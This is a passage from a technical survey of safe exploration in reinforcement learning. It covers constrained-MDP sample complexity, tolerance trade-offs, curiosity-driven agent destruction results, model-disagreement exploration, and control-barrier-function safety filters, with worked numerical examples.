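*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives corresponding rates for an agent that has to collect its own data. The agent needs on the order of N × A × H³ / ε² episodes under the relaxed requirement and N × A × H⁵ / (ε² × ζ²) under the strict one. The strict rate is (H/ζ)² times the relaxed rate, as expected from the mixing argument with H as the ceiling. It matches Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound with H in place of 1/(1 − γ), so an agent in the real environment needs about as much data as one with a simulator.

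But "zero violation" describes only the final policy the agent returns. While learning, the agent in Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm *subtracts* a bonus from the estimated cost of actions it has tried only a few times, so it may run policies that exceed the budget. The algorithm plans with a lower budget to offset this in the final policy. Their measure of violation during learning also lets underspending in some episodes offset overspending in others. A designer who needs every policy to stay within the budget from the first episode needs a method such as OptPess-LP, which *adds* the bonus to the estimated cost.

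A narrow margin also increases the data needed in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same factor of 1/(ε² × ζ²) when the agent maximises its average reward per step. For problems with several budgets, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines ζ as the smallest margin left in any budget, under the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. One tight budget therefore makes ζ small, however generous the others are.

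### The tolerance in E4's budgets

In E4, the tolerance also enters the safety budgets. The worked example from Bossens and Bishop has γ = 0.98, a maximum cost of 1, a total budget d of 25 and a safe-return budget d_s of 5, and allows four steps for wandering and returning. The known-state budget is then

d'' = 25 − 2 × 5 − 4 + ε = 11 + ε

and the planning budget l, the highest estimated cost the agent accepts, is d'' − 2ε = 11 − ε. The table gives the results for three tolerances and assumes a maximum reward of 1, so that G = 50.

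| Tolerance (ε) | Horizon T | Planning budget l | True cost at which a policy is sure to qualify | Cost limit for a safe return | Escape threshold (ε / G) | Step bound relative to ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 231 | 10.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.01 | 73 |
| 1 | 196 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 3 | 141 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.0008 |

The factor of 73 is the product of 32, from the term (1/ε)⁵, and (231/196)⁵, or about 2.3, from the longer horizon. The paper's proof calculates the horizon for ε/4 instead of ε, which makes the factor about 60.

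A large tolerance makes learning much shorter, but it excludes policies that are well within the total budget. At ε = 3, a policy with a true cost of 6 may fail the test, although the total budget is 25. The safe return also becomes harder because its cost limit falls from 4 to 2 while its length falls only from 196 steps to 141, which lowers the allowed average cost per step from 0.020 to 0.014. At ε = 5, only a policy with zero cost could serve as the safe return.

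Even with these exclusions, an accepted policy may have a true cost as high as 14 at ε = 3, compared with 11.5 at ε = 0.5, because the agent's cost estimates may be up to 2ε too low. The theorem allows both costs. The larger tolerance also lets the agent stop with a policy worth up to 3 less than the best one permitted.

A small tolerance relaxes the planning budget but exposes the agent to unknown states for longer. In the worst case, each trip outside the known states gives only one step of wandering, so the number of trips is proportional to the number of visits needed to make a state known. Halving ε from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that number by 16 × (231/196)⁴, or about 31. It also lowers the escape threshold, so the agent pursues exits with a 1 to 2 per cent chance of escape, which it would have ignored at ε = 1.

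Suppose the designer's model omits a hazard that damages the agent on one trip in 100,000. The chance of damage is about 1 per cent over 1,000 trips and about 27 per cent over 31,000. If the number of trips grew only with 1/ε², halving ε would raise it from 1,000 to 4,000, and the chance of damage would be about 4 per cent. An algorithm that needs fewer trips is therefore safer, even if each trip is as risky as before.

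### Separate tolerances for reward and cost

Much of this conflict arises because E4 uses one number for two purposes. Nothing in the argument requires it. The designer can choose a reward tolerance, ε_r, and a cost tolerance, ε_c, and use each where it belongs:

- The escape threshold is ε_r / G, and the final policy may fall ε_r short of the optimum.
- The margins on the planning budget and the safe return depend on ε_c.
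- The horizon is the longer of the two that the tolerances require.
- The transition probabilities must be accurate enough for both, because the agent uses them to predict both reward and cost.

With ε_r = 3 and ε_c = 0.5 in the worked example, the agent has a planning budget of 10.5 and a safe-return limit of 4.5, as in the first row of the table, but an escape threshold of 0.06, as in the last row. If its best chance of leaving the known states is 3 per cent, it exploits, whereas it would explore with a single tolerance of 0.5.

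The step bound is about 12 times the bound at ε = 1, compared with 73 times for a single tolerance of 0.5. The saving is only sixfold because estimating costs accurately still requires trying each action many times. The agent can do this in states it already knows to be safe, so accurate cost estimates don't necessarily require more visits to unknown states.

A designer can also derive the cost margin from the reward tolerance, ε. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* sets the margin at ε × ζ/32, where rewards and costs are averages per step between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.2, the margin is about 0.0003, which is 1/160 of ε. A margin of ε would be too large, because tightening a budget that already leaves little room can reduce the reward by much more than the budget was tightened.

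A cost margin can sometimes be larger than this. In the small example, with a budget of 0.05, a cost tolerance of 0.005 would limit any violation to a tenth of the budget. Under the relaxed requirement, that tolerance takes about 100 times as much data as a cost tolerance of 0.05, while requiring zero violation takes 40,000 times as much.

The same distinction applies to CoLSAFE-MDP, where ε is 2β̄ / (1 − γ). The designer sets one error limit, β̄, for both reward and safety, so if the designer lowers it to measure safety more accurately, the agent must also measure rewards more accurately than may be useful.

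### The case against a small tolerance

In *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, Kawaguchi objects to aiming for near-optimality when the agent's lifetime is short. An algorithm with a guarantee relative to V* has to keep exploring until its estimates are good enough to rule out a better policy. If ε is small, it may collect little reward for longer than it will be in use. Kawaguchi observes that researchers who tested such algorithms usually tuned the parameters until the algorithms performed well, but doing so lost the guarantee.

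Raising ε alone doesn't solve this. One of his tests uses a chain of five states with γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1, so no value exceeds 20, and every policy counts as ε-optimal once ε reaches 20. MBIE performed reasonably on this chain only with parameters that gave up the theoretical guarantee.

Kawaguchi limits how far the agent's optimism can depart from its data. He chooses a number h, and the agent plans as if it had tried each action h more times and reached the best possible next state every time. After n real tries of an action, the imaginary ones make up h / (n + h) of the evidence.

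| Real tries (n) | Share of imaginary tries at h = 8 | Error of an average, relative to n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.1 |

Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the optimism shrinks about 93-fold while the statistical error shrinks tenfold. The agent therefore stops exploring long before its estimates are precise and refines them while it exploits. In the usual methods, the optimism shrinks no faster than the error.

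Kawaguchi's guarantee therefore compares the agent with the value it would achieve using the most accurate model it could reach with h more tries of each action, rather than with V*. The number of steps spent on deliberate exploration is at most on the order of h × N × A / (ε² × (1 − γ)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. If h is large enough, the original guarantee relative to V* returns, but so does the long exploration.

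For many environments, this bound improves to a single power of 1/ε. The exceptions have an unknown transition that is fairly unlikely but has large consequences. An environment with a rare path to serious damage fits that description, so a designer concerned about safety can't count on the improvement.

Kawaguchi's method performed better than the alternatives in the chain. He also tested a continuous-state version on two problems. In the mountain car problem, where an underpowered car must first drive away from its goal to build up speed, the agent with h = 10 earned the most reward. An agent with a conventional guarantee reached the goal several times but kept exploring afterwards. In a simulation of HIV treatment with 1,000-day episodes, the agent had to learn both how the drugs affect the virus and what happens to the immune system without them. The conventional agent did reasonably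 well only with a tolerance larger than any total reward it achieved.

These two tests used a failure probability δ of 0.9, which makes the conventional guarantee nearly worthless, although values of 0.5 and 0.8 gave similar results. The tests still suggest that, on problems like these, an agent can learn to perform well without first proving that it is near-optimal.

Like MBIE's shrinking bonus, the remedy reduces repeated visits to poor regions but doesn't prevent the first visit.

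### Letting the tolerance fall to zero

With a fixed ε, an agent may settle for a slightly inferior policy forever. To make the shortfall eventually disappear, the designer has to lower the tolerance over time, so the agent never finishes exploring. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp algorithm, from his doctoral thesis *Theory of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013), lowers its tolerance this way in a very general setting. The next observation may depend on the agent's entire history, and states may never recur, so the agent can't count visits to them.

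The agent starts with a list of possible environments, which may be infinite, and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as it learns. At each decision, it works through these steps:

1. It finds the policy that it expects to provide the most information about which environment it is in, over a planning horizon.
2. If the expected information exceeds a threshold, it follows that policy for the whole horizon.
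3. Otherwise, it takes one step of the policy with the highest expected reward under its current probabilities.
4. The threshold falls gradually towards zero.

The expected information is the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty, which can be measured in bits. If the agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and the threshold stays at or above 0.1 bits, it explores at most 100 times on average, because each exploration removes at least 0.1 bits on average. As the threshold falls to 0.01 bits, the limit rises to 1,000. If the threshold falls slowly enough, the share of time the agent spends exploring tends to zero. Lattimore proves that the average shortfall from V* then also tends to zero, a property called weak asymptotic optimality.

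BayesExp thus decides when to explore without knowing V*, but its threshold is an amount of information, and learning that a state is bad counts as much as learning that it is good. Suppose the agent returns to the start state repeatedly, and the state behind the side door is equally likely to be a treasure or a pit. Reaching that state would provide one bit of information, but the agent gets there with probability 0.03, so each attempt to reach it provides 0.03 bits on average. If the threshold at step t is 1/√t bits, the agent starts using the door after about 1,100 steps.

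If the agent is 99 per cent sure that there is a pit, the expected information falls to 0.0024 bits. The agent waits about 170,000 steps, then uses the door anyway. If the door leads back to the familiar state, the agent learns nothing about the other state, so it keeps trying until it finds out whether there is a pit.

### Why the search for the optimum can destroy an agent

This problem extends beyond BayesExp. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) prove that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated, which roughly means that it has lost the ability to bring about its own destruction.

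The argument compares the real environment with an imaginary one:

1. Take an action that would destroy the agent, such as driving off a cliff, and suppose the agent has never done it.
2. Imagine an environment that is identical up to that moment but then gives the maximum reward forever. All the agent's data fit this environment as well as the real one.
3. The guarantee covers the imaginary environment too. An agent that stopped trying to drive off the cliff would fall short of the optimum there forever.
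4. The agent therefore has to keep trying for as long as it is able to, and in the real environment it eventually succeeds.

The destroyed agent still satisfies its guarantee, just as a wrecked agent satisfies E3's.

The theorem assumes that the guarantee covers an extremely broad class of environments, including ones in which the cliff leads to very high reward. It also makes what Cohen and colleagues call the "no heaven" assumption, that the best achievable value in the real environment doesn't approach the maximum possible value. An agent that already receives the maximum reward at every step can stop exploring because it has nothing to gain from the cliff in any environment. The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens, and a threshold that falls more slowly postpones it, perhaps beyond the time anyone intends to run the agent.

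Even when ε is above zero, an agent that must come within ε of the optimum in every environment can ignore the cliff only if its chance of reaching the edge is below about ε/G or its current policy is already worth at least G − ε.

Another approach, used by R-max and many later methods, is to assume that the environment has no traps. This makes a guarantee of optimality compatible with survival, but only if the assumption is true. Cohen and colleagues warn that routinely assuming this may have left researchers badly prepared to design exploration for dangerous environments.

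The designer can also shrink the class of environments the guarantee has to cover. If a rover's designer specifies how steep the ground can be between neighbouring cells, that rules out many environments in which an apparent cliff is safe to drive over. An agent with a certified safe set doesn't have to test for the remaining ones, because V* is defined only over policies that stay inside the set.

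Cohen and colleagues propose replacing V* as the standard with the performance of a mentor, such as a human operator. Their agent, Mentee, has to do only as well as the mentor in the long run. Mentee explores by handing control to the mentor and learning from what happens. It does this more often when it expects to gain more information, and the frequency falls towards zero as it learns. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee never has to try the cliff to satisfy its guarantee, but it may never discover a good policy that the mentor wouldn't have tried.

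## Switching when there are too many states to count

E3, R-max and E4 use visit counts to determine what the agent has learned, so the agent has to return to the same states many times. A robot that measures its position and speed precisely may never be in exactly the same state twice. Images cause the same problem. Pîslar and colleagues tested a game-playing agent that receives screens of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, and the number of possible screens has about 243,000 digits.

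If no state is ever visited m times, none becomes known, and an agent running E3 wanders forever because it makes its two plans only in known states. A gap test with bounds calculated from counts doesn't help either, because U stays near its maximum and L near zero. The agent has to use what it learned in some states to predict outcomes in others, and the test for switching has to measure how reliable those predictions are.

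### Covering the states with regions

The oldest solution is metric-E3, from *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003). The designer supplies a distance between state-action pairs, and a pair becomes known once the agent has made at least m tries close enough to it. The main assumption is that m nearby tries are enough to predict the pair's reward and next state with a small error, even if the next state is far away.

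The time the agent needs then depends on the covering number, which is roughly the number of regions needed to cover all the pairs. Strictly, it is the size of the largest cover from which no region could be dropped. Kakade and colleagues give the example of an agent with a camera in a maze. If the agent can predict the effects of moving anywhere it can see, the designer can set the distance between two points to zero when one is visible from the other and to infinity otherwise. The covering number is then the largest number of points that can be placed in the maze with no two in sight of each other. This number may be quite small even though the maze has infinitely many positions.

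The rest works as in E3. The agent makes one plan for exploiting and another for leaving the known pairs, and it explores if the second plan's value exceeds ε. Values here are average rewards per step between 0 and 1, so the ceiling is 1 and the threshold is again ε / G. The tolerance is still a guarantee, although errors from the planner and the local predictions add to the shortfall.

But Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, points out that the covering number may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The table shows this growth when each dimension needs ten intervals.

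| Problem | Dimensions | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 100 |
| Acrobot, a robot that has to swing itself upwards | 6 | 1 million |
| A remote-controlled race car, with its recent measurements | 45 | 10⁴⁵ |

The approach also depends on the distance function the designer chooses. Suppose two spots lie ten centimetres apart, one on firm ground and the other at the edge of a cliff. If the distance function puts them in the same region, then after m steps on firm ground the agent also treats the step over the edge as "known" and may include it in its exploitation policy.

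### Exploring where the models disagree

Henaff replaced the counts with a set of models. Each model predicts the next state for any state and action, and the agent keeps every model that fits its data so far. The method works in episodes of H steps with a limited list of actions, and the agent knows the reward of each state in advance. It repeats these steps:

1. For every policy, compare the states that the models predict at each step of the episode. Find the policy for which two of the models disagree most. This takes only computation, no steps in the environment.
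2. If the disagreement exceeds ε / A, where A is the number of actions, run that policy for a fixed number of episodes.
3. Measure each model's error on the new data and discard the models whose error is above a limit. Go back to step 1.
4. If no policy produces that much disagreement, pick any remaining model, compute the best policy in it and stop.

Exploration makes progress because two conflicting predictions can't both be right. Henaff proves that whenever the agent explores, at least one model's error is at least six times the limit for discarding it. The true model stays in the set if it was there at the start.

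When the agent stops, the true model is one of those that agree, so the model the agent picks is close to it. The threshold is ε / A because the agent compares predictions as if the last action before each one were random, which can shrink a disagreement about one particular action by a factor of A. Below the threshold, the predicted state probabilities differ by at most ε in total over the episode, whichever policy the agent follows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every policy's value in the chosen model is within ε/2 of its true value. As in E3, this error counts twice, once for the chosen policy and once for the optimal one, so the chosen policy is within ε of optimal.

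The number of episodes is at most of the order of

H⁵ × d² × A⁴ / ε² × (a logarithmic factor)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d measures how many independent ways the models have of being wrong. Imagine a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model, where each entry is the model's error in the places that policy visits at a given step. The rank of this table is the number of columns from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding, and d is the largest rank at any step. It never exceeds the number of states, and it can stay small when there are infinitely many states but only a few underlying factors drive the transitions. The number of candidate models matters only through the logarithm.

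This generality requires many more episodes on small problems. With three states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 5.8 billion episodes, compared with 2.4 million for the best methods that count visits. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

Disagreement among the models, like E3's escape probability, doesn't depend on how much reward the agent already gets, so it can cause pointless exploration. The designer can avoid this by using the same models for the gap test. U is then the highest value that any remaining model assigns to any policy, and L is the lowest value that any of them assigns to the current policy. Both bounds hold if the true model is in the set.

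### A handful of neural networks

The full algorithm has to go through every candidate model, which isn't feasible for a large set. Henaff's practical version, Neural-E3, trains four to eight neural networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. The agent plans actions that lead to states where the networks disagree. If planning for reward would take too much computation, the agent instead uses DQN, an ordinary value-learning method, to learn from the data it collected while exploring.

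Henaff tested Neural-E3 on three kinds of problem. The first was a combination lock with three states at each level, including a dead state from which the agent could not return to the others. In a harder variant, small rewards drew the agent towards the dead states. When the locks in this variant were long, only Neural-E3 found the best policy, while DQN and two other methods learned to collect the small rewards. Neural-E3 earned less than those methods while exploring.

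In the second, the agent saw an image of a maze that changed every episode. DQN solved only the smallest mazes, of 5 × 5 cells, and took many episodes to do so. A version of the method that explored at random did about as well as Neural-E3 on the smallest mazes but fell behind as the mazes grew.

In the mountain car problem, Neural-E3 succeeded within 300 episodes and DQN took about 1,200. A third method, which rewards the agent for novelty, began to collect reward only after 10,000. Neural-E3's advantage on Acrobot was smaller. Each comparison used three to five random seeds, so the large gaps are more convincing than the small ones.

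The theorem doesn't cover Neural-E3, because a few trained networks may not include the true model. The disagreement threshold then has to be tuned, and ε no longer limits the loss. Henaff says the main danger is that all the networks may agree on a wrong prediction about an unexplored region with high reward, and the agent would then stop exploring without finding it. If they wrongly agree that a slope is harmless, the agent may drive down it while exploiting.

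The method does not limit harm, even with a perfect set of models. The agent keeps entering the dead states of the lock as long as its models disagree about them. This does little harm only because the next episode starts afresh.

Later safe methods keep the model-based uncertainty but use it differently. According to Vignola and colleagues, ActSafe, a method from 2025, still explores first and then switches to exploiting for good, but within a cost constraint. SOOPER, described above, relies on a bonus for uncertainty instead. Vignola and colleagues object that a phase of pure exploration gives up reward early, while a bonus is hard to set and may lead the agent to explore too much or stop too soon.

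### Switching when rewards fall short of predictions

The methods so far need a model of the environment. Pîslar and colleagues looked for signals that an agent can calculate from its value estimates alone. Their agent has an exploit mode, in which it takes the action that looks best, and an explore mode. In one set of tests the agent explored by acting at random, and in another by seeking novelty, measured by one network's error in predicting the output of a second network with random weights.

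They compared two ways of starting an exploratory period. A blind trigger uses a counter or a fixed probability per step. An informed trigger uses what they call the value promise discrepancy:

discrepancy = | value estimated k steps ago − (discounted rewards since then + γ^k × value estimated now) |

In the side-door example, suppose the agent values the start state at 5.4. It chooses Work, gets no reward on the first step and arrives in the familiar state, which it values at 6. The discrepancy is 5.4 − 0.9 × 6 = 0. If it instead goes through the door to a state it values at 1, the discrepancy is 5.4 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.5, and the agent becomes more likely to explore.

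The size of the signal differs from game to game and shrinks as the estimates improve, so a fixed threshold would not work. The agent measures how large the current signal is compared with recent ones. The larger it is, the more likely the agent is to start exploring, with the probabilities scaled so that their average matches a target rate. If the target is 1 per cent and the signal is normally distributed, an average signal starts exploration with probability 0.6 per cent, and a signal two standard deviations above average with probability 4.5 per cent. A separate learning rule chooses among four target rates between 0.01 and 10 per cent, according to which gives the highest scores.

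This signal doesn't measure the distance from V*. An agent that always chooses Work gets exactly what it expected, even if the state behind the door is worth 10. Conversely, if a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an agent with perfect estimates still sees a discrepancy of 0.5 every time. The agent also explores at about the target rate however good its policy is, unless the learning rule sets a lower one. The method therefore replaces ε entirely with a tuned rate and doesn't guarantee near-optimality.

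Pîslar and colleagues ran the method on seven Atari games, with three random seeds and about two billion frames per run. Switching in the middle of an episode gave better average scores than taking single random actions 1 per cent of the time, choosing one mode per episode, or keeping one mode for the whole run. The total amount of exploration did not predict the score well, so the timing mattered too.

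The evidence for the informed trigger is weaker. It clearly beat the comparable blind trigger in only one game, *Frostbite*. With random exploration in *Phoenix*, only a blind variant escaped a poor strategy. Starting each episode with exploration reliably helped in some games and hurt in others. In early tests, a different signal, based on how much two value estimates differ over which actions are best, looked slightly better than the discrepancy.

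The experiments had no safety constraint, and a timing rule alone doesn't provide one. In *Frostbite*, for example, random actions can easily kill the player. Pîslar and colleagues note that an agent that alternates between two policies can reach states that neither would reach from the start of an episode. Showing that each mode is safe by itself therefore doesn't establish that switching between them is safe.

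### A cost limit in every sampled model

A set of models can also be used to test whether a policy is safe. If the policy stays within budget in every model, and one of the models is close to the real environment, then the policy stays roughly within budget there too. SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, uses this argument in a CMDP with continuous states and actions and episodes of T steps. It limits each policy's expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget.

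The agent estimates how the state changes with a Gaussian process, which gives an error range for each prediction. It also draws M complete candidate environments at random from what it considers plausible before learning. In each episode, it then does the following:

1. It trims every sampled model to the current error ranges.
2. It considers only policies whose expected cost is at most d minus a small margin in *every* sampled model.
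3. Among these, it considers only policies that are expected to pass through enough uncertainty, added up over the episode.
4. It runs the remaining policy with the highest predicted reward and updates its estimates.
5. If no policy passes both tests, it drops the third step, returns the best policy that passes the safety test and stops.

The third step replaces the switch between two plans. If the policy with the highest reward already yields enough information, the agent exploits. Otherwise, it gives up only as much reward as it needs to get that information, whereas an agent running E3 ignores reward altogether while it explores.

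The stopping rule uses the same reasoning as E3's lemma. When no safe policy passes through enough uncertainty, the agent can predict the value of every safe policy to within ε/2, so the policy it finally chooses is at most ε worse than the best safe one. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs stays within the expected budget and learning ends after a finite number of episodes, at most of the order of γ³ / ε². Here γ measures how much the agent can still learn from the data, and it grows slowly with the number of episodes.

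This theorem also restricts the optimum. The agent is within ε of the best policy that stays more than ε below the budget and can be reached from the initial safe policies by gradual changes that keep this margin throughout. As in E4, the tolerance ε is also a safety margin, so a large ε excludes policies that use most of the budget. Like the disagreement test, the uncertainty test does not depend on how much the agent could gain.

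The theoretical settings are far from practical. The uncertainty that the agent must look for is

ε × noise / (2 × T × β × the larger of the maximum reward and maximum cost)

where β sets the width of the error ranges. For T = 50, noise of 0.1, β = 3, ε = 1 and a maximum reward and cost of 1, this comes to 0.00033 over the whole episode, or about 0.000007 per step.

The number of samples can be a bigger problem. Suppose the state has two dimensions, the true environment differs moderately from the initial guess (a bound of 1 in the formula) and a random function has a 5 per cent chance of staying close enough to zero. With δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 3,300 sampled models, or about 130 billion with the race car's seven dimensions. Even 5 per cent is a high estimate, because in the two-dimensional case a cost margin of 1 over 50 steps requires one sample to lie within 0.00003 of the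 truth everywhere.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their tests with Gaussian processes and set the uncertainty threshold by hand. The theorem guarantees the tolerance, but in the experiments it is a tuned threshold. If the threshold is too high, the agent soon finds no policy that meets it and stops exploring; if it is too low, learning may take longer.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and came close to the best performance. A version that checked costs only in the average model broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

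These runs drew a new random prediction at every step, whereas the proof requires each sampled model to stay fixed throughout an episode. In a separate comparison on the same two tasks, the sampling method from the proof gave similar rewards and no violations. The planner also subtracted a penalty for breaking a constraint instead of ruling the policy out, so the theorem does not directly guarantee the safety observed on these tasks.

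For harder tasks, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They state that the theorems do not cover this version. They trained it on 25,000 recorded transitions from SOOPER's remote-controlled car task, then for 75 more episodes of online learning, with three random seeds. The agent improved on its initial policy and kept the energy lost in collisions within the budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. In five simulated tasks, SBSRL also stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER.

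If the error ranges are too narrow, the agent can lose both guarantees. The sampled models may all be far from the truth, and a dangerous policy may appear safe in all of them. The agent's estimated uncertainty also falls too early, so it stops collecting the data that might have revealed the mistake.

### Exploring when no action looks safe

In all these methods, the agent takes the risk of exploring to gain reward. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead explores because it can no longer tell which action is safe, and a car or an aircraft may not be able to stop.

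They use the strict form of safety, in which the state must never leave a given safe set. The designer supplies a function h, called a control barrier function, that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. For a car following another, h could be the distance to the car in front minus the distance the agent's car covers in 1.8 seconds. The agent may let h fall, but the maximum rate shrinks to zero as h does, so the car approaches the edge more and more slowly.

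A safety filter enforces this. An ordinary controller proposes an action, and the filter changes it as little as possible while keeping h from falling too fast. The agent doesn't know exactly how its actions affect h, so it uses a Gaussian process to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the rate of change for each action. The filter admits an action only if

lower bound on the rate of change of h ≥ −(allowed rate of fall) + κ/2

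where κ is a safety margin. Capone and colleagues call it ε, but it has nothing to do with V*. They assume that in every state some action beats the allowed rate by at least κ, although the agent may not know which one.

When the highest lower bound has dropped to the right-hand side, the filter is about to run out of admissible actions, so the agent explores. It takes the action with the highest *upper* bound, measures the effect, updates its estimates and checks the filter again.

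If h may fall by at most 1 metre per second and κ = 0.4, then the lower bound must be at least −0.8.

| Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Brake hard | −1.2 | 0.5 |

Neither action passes the filter, so the agent brakes hard because that action might be the safest of all. If the measurement narrows the range for braking to between −0.3 and 0.1, braking passes and exploration ends. Optimism about costs makes sense here because the agent knows that a safe action exists, so the most promising candidate either works or turns out to be worse than it looked. In earlier methods, such optimism led the agent into danger.

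The proof relies on the margin κ/2, which ensures that the agent is still some distance from the edge of the safe set when it starts exploring. After a limited number of measurements, the filter must have an admissible action again, and if the agent measures often enough, this happens before h reaches zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then never leaves the safe set. (The printed condition on the time between measurements has its inequality reversed, since as written it would require infrequent measurements.) The number of measurements grows roughly with 1/κ², and the agent has to take them within a distance proportional to κ, so halving the margin means measuring about eight times as often.

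Capone and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with 100,000 measurements per second, about 1,700 times the rate of the race car's controller. The agent had no initial model of how its actions affected the system. In the cruise-control test, it explored often for about six seconds, after which it had enough data that it no longer needed to explore. A simulated quadcopter needed about two seconds and then hovered in place. Both systems stayed within the safe set. With less frequent measurements, some runs failed, but over 100 runs per setting, fewer failed when the agent chose the most promising action than when it chose a random one.

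This switch does not depend on reward, so it needs no estimate of V*. Capone and colleagues say they do not address performance. As long as the filter has an admissible action, the agent follows the ordinary controller as closely as it can and never looks for a better controller. A designer who also wants a near-optimal policy has to add a second reason to explore, along with a tolerance on value.

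The method depends heavily on the error ranges, because they determine which actions pass the filter and when exploration starts. If the ranges are too narrow, the filter may admit an action that drives the car towards the edge too fast. The agent then doesn't explore, since it seems to have a safe action. If the ranges are too wide, the agent explores more often than it needs to, and the proof requires faster measurements, which the hardware may not allow.
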